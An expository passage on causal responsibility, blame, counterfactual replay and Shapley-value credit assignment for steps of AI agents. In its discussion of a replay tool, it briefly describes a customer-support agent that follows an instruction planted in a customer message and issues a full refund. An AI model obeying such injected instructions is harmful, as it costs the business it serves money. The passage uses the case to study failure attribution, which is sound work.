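Under the 2004 formula, the database lookup has degree 1, the same as the calculation, because N counts only variables whose values differ from the actual ones. B keeps its actual value of 0, so N is 0. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a later formula that goes with the modified definition. In this formula the degree is 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number we hold fixed, and we choose both sets of variables to make k as small as possible. The database lookup is one variable and the closed encyclopedia is another, so k is 2 and the degree is 1/2.

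| Step | Redundant run, either formula | Backup run, 2004 formula | Backup run, later formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup (A) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Encyclopedia lookup (B) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculation (C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Polite closing (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 1 1/2 |

The gap widens as the agent gets more fallbacks. Suppose it has a third source, which it opens only if the database and the encyclopedia both fail. To make success depend on the database, we have to hold two sources closed, so the later formula gives 1/3. With n unused fallbacks it gives 1/(n + 1), while the 2004 formula still gives 1. The later formula makes sense if we want to know how much success depended on the database lookup, but it is a poor guide to where the answer came from, because a lookup that supplied the whole answer loses credit for each unused fallback.

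Chockler and Halpern discuss the same issue with Suzy and Billy. When Suzy's rock hits first, her throw has degree 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. But this means imagining that Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses even when Suzy doesn't throw. If we rule out such settings, we have to suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

The same restriction would affect the database lookup more. If we rule out the contingency in which the agent breaks its own routine and leaves the encyclopedia closed, no other contingency makes success depend on the database, so the lookup's degree of responsibility drops to 0. We could restore it to 1/2 by adding a variable for whether the encyclopedia has the figure. The lookup that produced the answer can therefore have degree 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on the conventions we adopt.

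### Responsibility and blame

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing what happened and how the world works. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for an agent that had to act without this knowledge. It is the average of the action's degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by each situation's probability.

Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, when the agent copies an out-of-date price from a supplier's official page, copying the price has degree of responsibility 1 for the wrong invoice. If the agent reasonably believed that one such page in fifty is out of date, its degree of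 blame is 1/50.

How much blame someone bears depends on whose beliefs we use to calculate it, and when those beliefs were held. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug whose side effects he has never heard of, and they kill the patient. Relative to what he believed at the time, he bears no blame. A lawyer would argue that he should have known, and would calculate the blame from the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature.

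The degree of blame changes again if it is based on beliefs held after the event. Suppose that spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and that a cold costs him $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying's expected cost to him is 10% of $300, or $30. Once he has a cold, there is a two-thirds chance that he would have caught it anyway and a one-third chance that the spraying caused it. The degree of blame is now 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. Similarly, when a person looks back at a failed run, the failure itself makes it more likely that a risky step did harm.

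The same average works for a judge who can't see how a run unfolded. Suppose a user gets the right population density and thinks the agent was equally likely to have followed the Redundant or the Backup run. By the 2004 formula, the database lookup's expected degree of responsibility is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4, and the encyclopedia lookup's is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4. Halpern uses blame similarly for the polluted river. Company B isn't a cause of the fish dying under the modified definition, but someone who is unsure how much each company dumped still assigns it some blame.

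This narrow notion of blame leaves out the agent's intentions and whether the agent had a better option. Chockler and Halpern say that both are needed for moral judgments.

### Agents that take several steps

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the degree of responsibility to teams whose members act several times and each see only part of what is going on. An agent's degree is the largest value, over all the causes of the outcome, of

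m / k

where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and its contingency together. Suppose one agent does both lookups in the Redundant run and a second agent does the calculation. Under the modified definition the lookups are a joint cause, so the first agent has m = 2, k = 2 and a degree of 1. If a different agent did each lookup, each would have 1/2.

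They argue that the usual definitions neglect an agent's reasons for acting. In one of their examples, an assassin can reach the victim's table twice, and poisons the water unless he has already done so. He poisons it on the first visit and leaves it alone on the second, and the victim dies. If we change only his first action, he poisons the water on the second visit instead, so we have to set both actions to "don't poison" to save the victim. When we apply the but-for test to combinations of actions, the cause of death is therefore the poisoning on the first visit together with the restraint on the second. But he held back on the second visit only because he had already poisoned the water, and he hasn't done that in the case where we change his first action.

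The proposed remedy is a condition called counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state, meaning whatever it bases its choice on, in the hypothetical situation used to establish the cause. In the assassin example, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition correctly counts the first visit as the cause while holding the second fixed, but it violates the condition in other cases.

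In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine. The assassin watches him and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because if we keep the poison in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. In reality the bodyguard couldn't have saved him, since the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

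To exclude such causes, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a condition called actual cause-witness minimality. The cause and its contingency together must not contain a smaller set of actions that is enough by itself. Here the assassin's choice of drink is enough, so the bodyguard's choice doesn't count as a cause. Ranking situations by normality doesn't help. Given what the assassin wants, a world with poison and antidote in the same drink is less normal than what happened, and if we exclude that world, the death has no cause.

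Their own definition builds in both conditions:

1. Find a minimal set of actions that we have to control in order to prevent the outcome.
2. Put an action from this set in the cause if the agent would still have been in the same information state when it took the action.
3. Put the other actions from the set in the contingency.

In the Backup run, the agent decides whether to use the encyclopedia after seeing whether the database worked. That decision therefore goes into the contingency, and the database lookup is the cause.

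Language-model agents usually choose each step based on the whole transcript so far, so once we change one step, the agent takes every later step in a different information state. Under the definition, a cause can then include only one of the agent's steps, the earliest of those we control. If the agent in the Redundant run consults the database and then the encyclopedia, only the database lookup counts as a cause, and if it reverses the order, only the encyclopedia lookup does. It is hard to see why the order should decide which of two equally good lookups deserves credit.

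Another weakness of the m/k formula is that an agent can lower its own degree by being ready to make more mistakes. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1, but one who would have tried again has degree 1/2, because his second visit goes into the contingency and raises k to 2. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own actions in the contingency out of k, so the persistent assassin also gets 1. For good outcomes, this change removes a penalty for being careful, so an agent that does both lookups in the Backup run gets 1 for them instead of 1/2.

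They also replace the largest value with a weighted average over every pairing of a cause with a contingency and a set of alternative actions:

degree = Σ b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c

An agent with many ways to change the outcome had more power over it than an agent with one. The weights b_c are not fixed. We might count each cause once, count every alternative that would have helped, or give more weight to alternatives that would have helped more. In the researchers' card game example, most of the responsibility shifts from one player to the other as the weights reflect more of this information.

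### How often the definitions disagree

In the card game Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered 1 to N and bids one of them for each prize card that turns up. In the researchers' version, two teams of two add up their bids, and the higher total wins the prize's value in points. The researchers studied one team, whose players followed simple fixed rules. For each N from 4 to 8, they took 50 games that this team failed to win and searched for sets of up to four actions that would have changed the result.

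When N was 6, the team took 12 actions per game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition treated two or more actions as parts of causes in violation of counterfactual eligibility, and the but-for test did so for three or more. At least half of the games had 13 or more causes under the modified definition, of which four or more failed the minimality condition.

In the most affected games, correcting these violations changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on how Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated the degrees. Typical changes were smaller. The m/k formula was the most sensitive to corrections for eligibility, but corrections for minimality changed its degrees in only one game out of 250.

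The researchers chose the two conditions themselves, so the violations don't prove the older definitions wrong. But the experiment shows that these definitions routinely violate the conditions in an ordinary card game with simple players, not only in contrived stories about assassins.

### Computing the degrees

A degree of responsibility can only be 0 or one of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For a run of 64 steps, it might first test whether the degree is at least 1/32 and then, depending on the result, whether it is at least 1/16 or 1/48. About six tests are enough, but each can be as hard as deciding whether an event is a cause at all.

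Degrees of responsibility are easier to compute for some plans. Alechina and colleagues study team plans, such as a highway upgrade in which one crew lays cables and another then surfaces the road. If there is only one way to meet each task's preconditions, a program can compute the degrees in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the plan. If a plan includes alternatives but no task can undo progress in the model, finding a cause still takes polynomial time, but computing its degree is NP-complete. If a failed plan needed ten tasks and nobody did any of them, each omission has degree 1/10.

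For harder cases, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, approximate the degrees of responsibility within a fixed computing budget. Their program searches a tree of possible changes to the agents' actions, spends more time on promising branches, and prunes others using the structure of the definition, such as its minimality condition. When the chance events behind a game are unknown, the program samples possibilities that fit the record and averages the resulting degrees, much as in the calculation of blame.

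In tests on Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, this method almost always came closer to the exact degrees of responsibility than random or brute-force search. However, when the record contained too little information about the chance events, even unlimited computing might not have produced a good approximation.

### Degrees for teams of language-model agents

Du and Chen built Audita to assign responsibility when a team of AI agents, which may control robots, causes harm. Each message in the team's record lists the earlier messages it acts on and the effect its author intends. Audita first checks whether that effect occurred and contributed to the harm. If a safety lock stopped a machine before it could carry out a command, for example, Audita excludes the command at this stage.

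Each cause among the remaining messages, under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, gets a grade of 1/k, with k as in the later formula. An agent's degree of responsibility is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. Du and Chen say that this reproduces the 2004 degree, but the two differ in the Backup run. They also say that the degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the incident without it and checks that the risk of harm falls by a set margin.

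A final stage adds duties, such as an obligation to check other agents' answers. Audita labels an agent culpable only if the agent both violated a duty and helped cause the harm. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

The first test of Audita used a team of agents solving school maths problems, with planted faults. Three solvers worked in parallel, and an aggregator had a duty to combine their answers properly. Of 145 failures, 138 involved both a solver and the aggregator, so any method that names a single culprit would miss one of them. A second test, CulpaBench, used simulated factory incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. The error in the table is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility a method reported and the true degrees. A candidate's Shapley value here is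 the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the candidates could join.

| Method | Error on maths failures | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 | not reported |
| Audita, without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
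| Language model naming a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |

When Audita wasn't told what each agent was supposed to do, it did no better on the maths failures than changing one step at a time, and much worse than Shapley values. It also did worse than a language model on CulpaBench. Most of its advantage therefore comes from knowing the agents' duties. The comparison also favours Audita because the "true" degrees of responsibility are Chockler-Halpern degrees that take duties into account. Zero error on CulpaBench is good evidence that the program computes these degrees correctly, but doesn't show that they are the right degrees to compute. With the smallest language model, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita on the maths failures (0.041 against 0.111).

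Audita's check on whether an effect arrived is valuable by itself. Two CulpaBench incidents have identical transcripts, but in one the second command never took effect. Any method that uses only the transcript must give both incidents the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. In 300 incidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

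These results rest on three assumptions: that the system can rerun the agents exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody has stolen the keys agents use to sign their messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it didn't shift any onto the wrong agents. The computation also doubles with each additional candidate message, and it can handle only about eight within one second.

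Audita depends most on exact reruns. With a commercial model that may answer differently each time, it can only estimate the effect of removing a cause by running the task repeatedly. On 184 recorded failures that nobody could rerun, a simplified version of Audita picked the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models that only read the log.

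## How can we know what would have happened after a different step?

A log records what an agent did. To apply the but-for test, the Halpern-Pearl definitions or the degrees of responsibility, we also need to know what would have happened if a step had been different. We could work this out for the Redundant and Backup runs because we wrote their equations. When chance affects a real agent's run, we may not be able to work it out even if we know all the probabilities exactly.

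### Why the probabilities are not enough

Suppose an agent can use either of two search engines and succeeds half the time with each. It uses the first on a particular task and fails. Would it have succeeded with the second?

That depends on why it succeeds half the time. If every task suits exactly one of the engines, and half the tasks suit each, then the second engine would have worked. If half the tasks can be done with either engine and the other half with neither, then the second engine would have failed too. The success rates would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell which explanation is right from past runs, however many we have. Assigning the engines at random doesn't help, because each task still gets only one of them. We would have to try both engines on the same task under identical conditions.

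*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract version of this example. With two options and two outcomes, there are four kinds of case: only the first option works, only the second works, both work, or neither does. We need three numbers to know how common each kind is, since the four shares add up to 100%. The data provide only two, the success rate for each option.

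*Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) has an example from epidemiology in which two-thirds of people with a risk factor get a disease, and one-third of people without it do. Two models fit these figures. In the first, half of all people get the disease only if they have the risk factor, and one-sixth get it only if they don't. In the second, those shares are one-third and zero. For someone with both the risk factor and the disease, the chance that they would have stayed healthy without the risk factor is 3/4 in the first model and 1/2 in the second.

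An epidemiologist would reject the first model, because it implies that the risk factor protects some people. This judgment assumes that a change that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents that outcome in any individual case, which statisticians call monotonicity. The calculation of blame for the neighbour's cold also relied on this assumption. If spraying the cornfield can also prevent some colds, the chance that it caused his cold could be anything from one-third to 1.

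Triantafyllou and colleagues faced the same difficulty in the card games they studied. They knew the rules and every player's probabilities, but these didn't determine what the opponents would have played after a different card. They had to choose a causal model, and they chose a Gumbel-max model. They warn that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes.

### The Gumbel-max model

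Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, asked whether patients who died would have lived if a computer had chosen their treatment. A patient's condition can change in more than two ways, so monotonicity is no longer enough to determine the answer. In their example, a step can lead to any of four outcomes, and outcome 2 happened.

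| Outcome | Probability after the actual step | Probability after the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

A program can draw one of four outcomes by dividing a line into four stretches, each as long as one outcome's probability, and picking a random point on the line. To find out what would have happened after a different step, we keep the same point and change the lengths to match the probabilities after that step. The point now falls in outcome 3 if the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but in outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders give the right probabilities, so we can't use data to choose between them. But outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the different step made it less likely and left outcome 2 exactly as likely as before.

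Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, the alternative step could have led to outcome j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

where p is an outcome's probability after the actual step and p′ its probability after the alternative. In the example, outcome 2 could have happened again or given way to outcome 4, but not to outcome 3. When there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

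The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome a score,

score of j = log pⱼ + gⱼ

and the outcome with the highest score happens. Each g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can produce by drawing u evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). Each outcome then wins with exactly the right probability. To find out what would have happened, we keep every g and replace p with p′. Another outcome can overtake the actual one only if its probability has grown relative to it, which is why the model is stable. If nobody recorded the g's, a program can draw many sets of them and keep those that would have produced the actual outcome. In the example, outcome 2 would have happened again with a probability of 77%, and outcome 4 would have happened otherwise.

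Stability is an assumption based on intuition, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their model from others with the same probabilities. The answers also depend on accurate probabilities. In a simulation with 1,000 sepsis patients, they tested a treatment policy based on a model that left out blood glucose and diabetes. The policy looked better than the existing treatment on standard estimates, but it was much worse. In 10% of the cases, the patient died and the model predicted that the policy would most likely have saved them. The full record of one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while their glucose was dangerously low. The prediction was far too optimistic, but it helped identify a case for a reviewer to examine.

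### Replay with fresh luck

Software agents are easier to study than patients, because we can often run them again. In a replay, we restore a run to an earlier point, change one step and let the agent continue. If the agent continues with fresh random numbers, many replays show what tends to happen after the change. If it reuses the original run's random numbers, the replay shows what would have happened in that particular run.

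*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that uses fresh randomness. In one example, a message to a customer-support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but the agent had decided to do so one step earlier.

The tool can resample a step from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool call's result, edit the agent's context, or switch to another model from that step on. To find the cause of a failure, it resamples each step in turn, lets the agent finish several times, and measures how much the rate of bad outcomes differs from the original run.

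However, redrawing an early step also redraws every later step. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at step 5 that it makes only one time in ten. If we redraw step 2, nine out of ten replays succeed, even though step 2 had nothing to do with the mistake. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, rather than the step with the largest effect, and calls it the point of commitment. Awkwardly, more replays make smaller effects detectable, so the point of commitment can move to a later step just because someone ran more replays.

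Shah tested the tool on small artificial models with known causes. In a model with three steps, it correctly identified the middle one as decisive. In another, where failure required mistakes at two steps, the tool's Shapley value option gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about 0. The values summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work, but they don't measure how well the tool does on real failures. Its demonstrations use mock tools because replaying a real refund could issue the refund twice.

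*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a correction instead of sampling it again. Given the failed step and its context, a language model writes three minimal corrections. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. This score is close to the but-for test. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

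| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| Programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Difficult search questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

In most repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1, so the method narrows down the search. But the two browsing tasks had no program that could carry out the rest of the run, so a language model predicted the outcome. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand for each of these tasks and found that 90.9% were valid for search questions and 86.2% for medical browsing.

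The model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points for search questions and 6 for medical browsing. Many of the successful corrections may therefore have supplied information that the agent could not have obtained at that step. In those cases, a score of 1 shows that someone who knew the answer could have repaired the run at that step, which is weak evidence that the original step was a mistake.

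Chance can also produce a score of 1. If an agent restarted from a harmless step succeeds 20% of the time, replacing that step three times with something equally harmless gives a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of at least one success. A fair test would compare corrections with the same number of plain retries. A repair can also succeed without finding the cause. In programming, asking a model to criticize and revise its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, usually with much larger edits.

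### Replay with the same luck

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how much the choice of luck matters. In his example, an agent makes a lookup and later a tool call, and each is either 1 or 0:

score = ½ × lookup + ½ × call

The lookup is 1 half the time. The call matches the lookup 90% of the time and has the opposite value otherwise. The agent also takes two steps that affect nothing, one before the lookup and one after it. In the run we want to explain, the lookup and the call are both 1, so the score is 1. The table shows how far the average score falls when we redraw each step, along with the step's advantage for comparison.

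| Step | Fresh luck | Same luck | Later steps frozen | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant opening step | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Irrelevant middle step | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If we redraw the irrelevant opening step with fresh randomness, the agent also makes the lookup again, and the average score falls to 0.5. Redrawing the lookup itself has the same effect, so the two steps look equally important. If we keep the randomness the same, the lookup comes out as before, and the opening step gets zero credit.

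Fresh luck causes this trouble only because we compare the replays with a single run that happened to go well. We could instead start one set of replays just before a step and another just after it. The difference between their average results is the step's advantage, which is 0 for both irrelevant steps.

Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 simulated runs of this example. The rule selected the tool call in all 60, but the lookup had the largest same-luck effect in 52. He doesn't conclude that either method is wrong, since Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became settled, while the same-luck effect finds the step whose own action made the difference.

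The column for frozen steps comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a cause's direct effect from the effect that passes through something in between. If we redraw the lookup and hold the tool call at 1, the score falls by 0.25 on average, which is the lookup's direct effect. The other 0.25 passes through the call, which usually copies the lookup.

Such figures don't always work as shares, because the two effects can have opposite signs. For example, a document can support approving a loan and also prompt a later check that raises an objection. In one of Mahale's variants, the effect through the later step is 4/3 of the total. He had planned to rank steps by this share until he noticed the problem.

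A same-luck effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In one run out of ten, for example, the tool call does the opposite of the lookup. Changing the lookup then raises one half of the score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total stays at 0.5. Redrawing also gives zero for any step at which the agent always does the same thing, because the action doesn't change. To learn the effect of such a step, we have to force a different action.

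The same luck can also mean different things, depending on how the software picks words. A changed step slightly alters the model's probabilities for the next word. In one of Mahale's simulations, two runs that picked their word at the same random point on a line chose the same word 41% of the time. With a method designed to maximize agreement, they chose the same word 82% of the time. Both methods give each run the correct probabilities. Oberst and Sontag faced the same problem, but engineers can settle it for an agent by deciding how to build the sampler. The answer then applies to that sampler, and another sampler with the same probabilities might give a different one.

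Replays also have to reproduce the original run exactly when nothing changes, and many systems fail at this. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token. The model produced 80 different texts because the servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly affects the arithmetic. With software that removes this dependence, the model produced the same text every time. Mahale planned to test whether companies' records identify the steps with the largest effects, but had no suitable live system to study.

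### TWICE

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) presents TWICE, a method that uses shared luck to train agents to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search tool and the grader always return the same result for the same input, so the only source of chance is the model's choice of words.

TWICE uses the Gumbel-max model to choose each token, and labels the random numbers by run, turn, line and position in the line. To judge turn 2, it draws an alternative turn 2 from the same policy with fresh random numbers, then continues from turn 3 with the numbers from the original run. The labels are necessary because the alternative may be longer or shorter than the original. If the software used random numbers in order, one extra token would change which random number each later token received.

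The credit for the turn is

D = U − U′

where U is the score of the original run and U′ the score of its twin. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. On average, D equals the advantage of the original turn. Each run by itself has the same probabilities as any ordinary run of the agent, and the average of a difference is the difference between the averages, however closely the two runs are related. Poorly matched luck therefore can't bias the credit. It only makes it noisier:

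variance of D = (1 − ρ) × variance with independent luck

Here ρ is the correlation between the twins' scores. In the researchers' tests it averaged 0.57, so sharing luck reduced the variance to 43% of what it would have been.

Suppose a query gives the agent a 55% chance of success, and its usual choices at that point give it 45%. If the two outcomes are independent, a single comparison credits the query 30% of the time, penalizes it 20% of the time, and is a tie otherwise. With a correlation of 0.57 between them, the credits fall to 16% and the penalties to 6%. The average credit is 0.1 either way, but the agent gets far fewer penalties for a good decision.

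Sharing luck helps more when effects are smaller. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many comparisons with independent luck, but only about twice as many with twins, provided that the worse choice rarely comes out ahead. Twins also match best when the effect is small. In the tests, ρ was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered and 0.21 for the most important ones.

To check how accurate the credit was, Surio and colleagues estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 reruns of each. They compared TWICE with several other methods, including GRPO, CRR and VinePPO. GRPO gives every token in a run the same credit. CRR replays from an alternative step, as TWICE does, but with independent randomness. VinePPO estimates the chance of success before and after each turn from separate reruns. The table shows how often each method gave credit with the wrong sign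 to decisions that mattered, and the trained agents' average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

| Method | Wrong sign | Correct answers, smaller model | Correct answers, larger model | Text generated in training, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
| CRR | 21.7% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 18.6% | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 6.9% | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

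The drop from 21.7% to 6.9% overstates the improvement, because TWICE more often gives no credit at all. Among the comparisons used for training, 71% of its twins tied and so gave no credit, 7% had the wrong sign, and 22% had the right sign. For CRR, the figures were 48%, 22% and 30%. TWICE thus gave correct credit less often, but when it gave any credit, it was right about three-quarters of the time, compared with 58% for CRR. In a small artificial task, shared and independent luck were about equally good at finding the sign of an effect from one comparison if ties were broken at random. With 16 comparisons, shared luck was right 89% of the time and independent luck 76%.

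Shared randomness accounts for only 1.5 of the 5.3 points that the smaller model gained with TWICE over GRPO. When the researchers made the randomness independent and left everything else the same, the model's score fell by 1.5 points, to 41.2% of questions answered correctly. When they used one random seed per run instead of labelled numbers, ρ fell to 0.29 and the model scored 41.6%.

TWICE needs tools that return the same result when called again, so web search results have to come from a stored copy. It can tolerate some noise. When the researchers randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, ρ fell to 0.36, but TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. The agents made at most eight searches per question, and matching the randomness between runs is harder when the runs are longer.

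Surio and colleagues describe credit assignment as a question about what would have happened in this particular run. But TWICE estimates the advantage, which concerns what tends to happen after a decision. The same-luck replay reduces the noise in this estimate. A single value of D compares this run with one alternative, but a trainer relies on the average of many such values.

### When replay and freezing disagree

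In the Backup run, replay and the Halpern-Pearl definitions disagree about the database lookup (A). If we make the lookup fail and let the agent continue, with either fresh luck or the same luck, it recovers by using the encyclopedia, so replay gives A no credit. The Halpern-Pearl definitions count A as a cause because they let us keep the encyclopedia closed when the lookup fails.

More replays wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The database lookup has a direct effect of 1, because the agent fails without it if the encyclopedia stays closed. It also has an effect of −1 through the encyclopedia, because the agent doesn't use this backup when the lookup succeeds. The two effects cancel, as the two halves of the score do in some runs of Mahale's example.

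Replay is better for deciding what to change. Paying for a more reliable database won't help the agent answer more questions correctly while the encyclopedia works. But this holds only for the current agent. If the owner then drops the encyclopedia to save money, the database lookup becomes indispensable. Training can also change an agent's fallbacks, so a trainer has to repeat the replays as the agent changes.

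Freezing shows better than replay where a result came from. If the population figure turns out to be wrong, someone should correct the database, but replay gives them no reason to look there. Freezing can also reveal a mistake when a second one would have led to the same result. Suppose an agent takes an old price from a supplier's page, and would have taken the same old price from a saved copy if the page hadn't loaded. Blocking the page and replaying the run gives the same wrong invoice, so the page appears harmless. If we also keep the agent from opening the saved copy, the wrong price never reaches the invoice. The owner needs to correct both sources.

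However, freezing steps can describe behaviour the agent would never show. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the agent would have been to take the frozen steps after the change. In his example, that probability is 10% when the lookup changes. In the Backup run it is zero, because the agent always opens the encyclopedia when the database fails. An engineer could still run the test by disabling the encyclopedia. Freezing an opponent's response is harder to justify. It is why, under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice of drink counts as a cause of a death he couldn't have prevented.

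Replay fits better for training on a user's approval of the Backup run, since the aim is to make future runs succeed more often, while freezing fits better for explaining to the user how the agent got this answer. Neither method gives the lookups in the Redundant run any credit if we change them one at a time, because the other lookup is still enough for the run to succeed.

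## How do Shapley values divide credit among steps?

The Shapley value gives some credit to both lookups in the Redundant run because it also counts what a step adds when other steps are missing. The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

### The formula and the axioms

Game theorists call the members players and any set of them a coalition. A function v gives the value v(S) that each coalition S can achieve by itself, and the empty coalition has value 0. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the value rises when that player joins:

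φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that leaves out player i. |S| is the number of players in S, and n is the number of players in total. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the players in S come before i.

Let the steps of the Redundant run be the players, and let a missing step count as a failed step. A coalition then has value 1 if it contains the calculation (C) and at least one of the database lookup (A) and the encyclopedia lookup (B), and 0 otherwise. The polite closing (D) never adds anything, so only the order of the other three matters. C completes the success in four of the six orders (ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA), A in one (CAB) and B in one (CBA). Each step's credit is the fraction of orders in which it completes the success, so C gets 2/3, A and B get 1/6 each, and D gets 0.

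Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The Redundant run shows why the axioms leave no choice. With 1 for a step that is present and 0 for one that is missing, we can write

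Success = AC + BC − ABC

The first term is a game that needs both A and C. By efficiency and symmetry, A and C get 1/2 each, and the other steps get nothing because they are null players. In the same way, the second term gives 1/2 each to B and C. The last term takes 1/3 from each of the three. By additivity, A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. We can break up any game in this way.

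The sum of two yes-or-no games may not be a yes-or-no game, so additivity doesn't fit them well. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) cites a version of the theorem for such games that replaces additivity with the transfer axiom.

### What takes the place of a missing step?

A missing step needn't be a failure. Suppose we redraw each missing step with a one-half chance of success and hold the others fixed. The run then succeeds with these probabilities:

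| Steps held fixed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| One or both lookups | 0.5 |
| Calculation only | 0.75 |
| Calculation and at least one lookup | 1 |

The credit to divide is now 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The database lookup adds 1/8 if it comes before both the calculation and the encyclopedia lookup, which happens in a third of the orders. It adds 1/4 if it comes after the calculation but before the encyclopedia lookup, which happens in a sixth of the orders. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its share is therefore 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12. The encyclopedia lookup gets the same share, and the calculation gets 11/24.

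Shapley values and degrees of responsibility measure different things. The degrees of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 reflect how many other things must change before success depends on a given step. The shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are how often each step would turn the run from failure to success if every step started as a failure and we switched them to success one at a time in a random order. The shares of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12 divide the run's improvement over an agent that gets each step right half the time.

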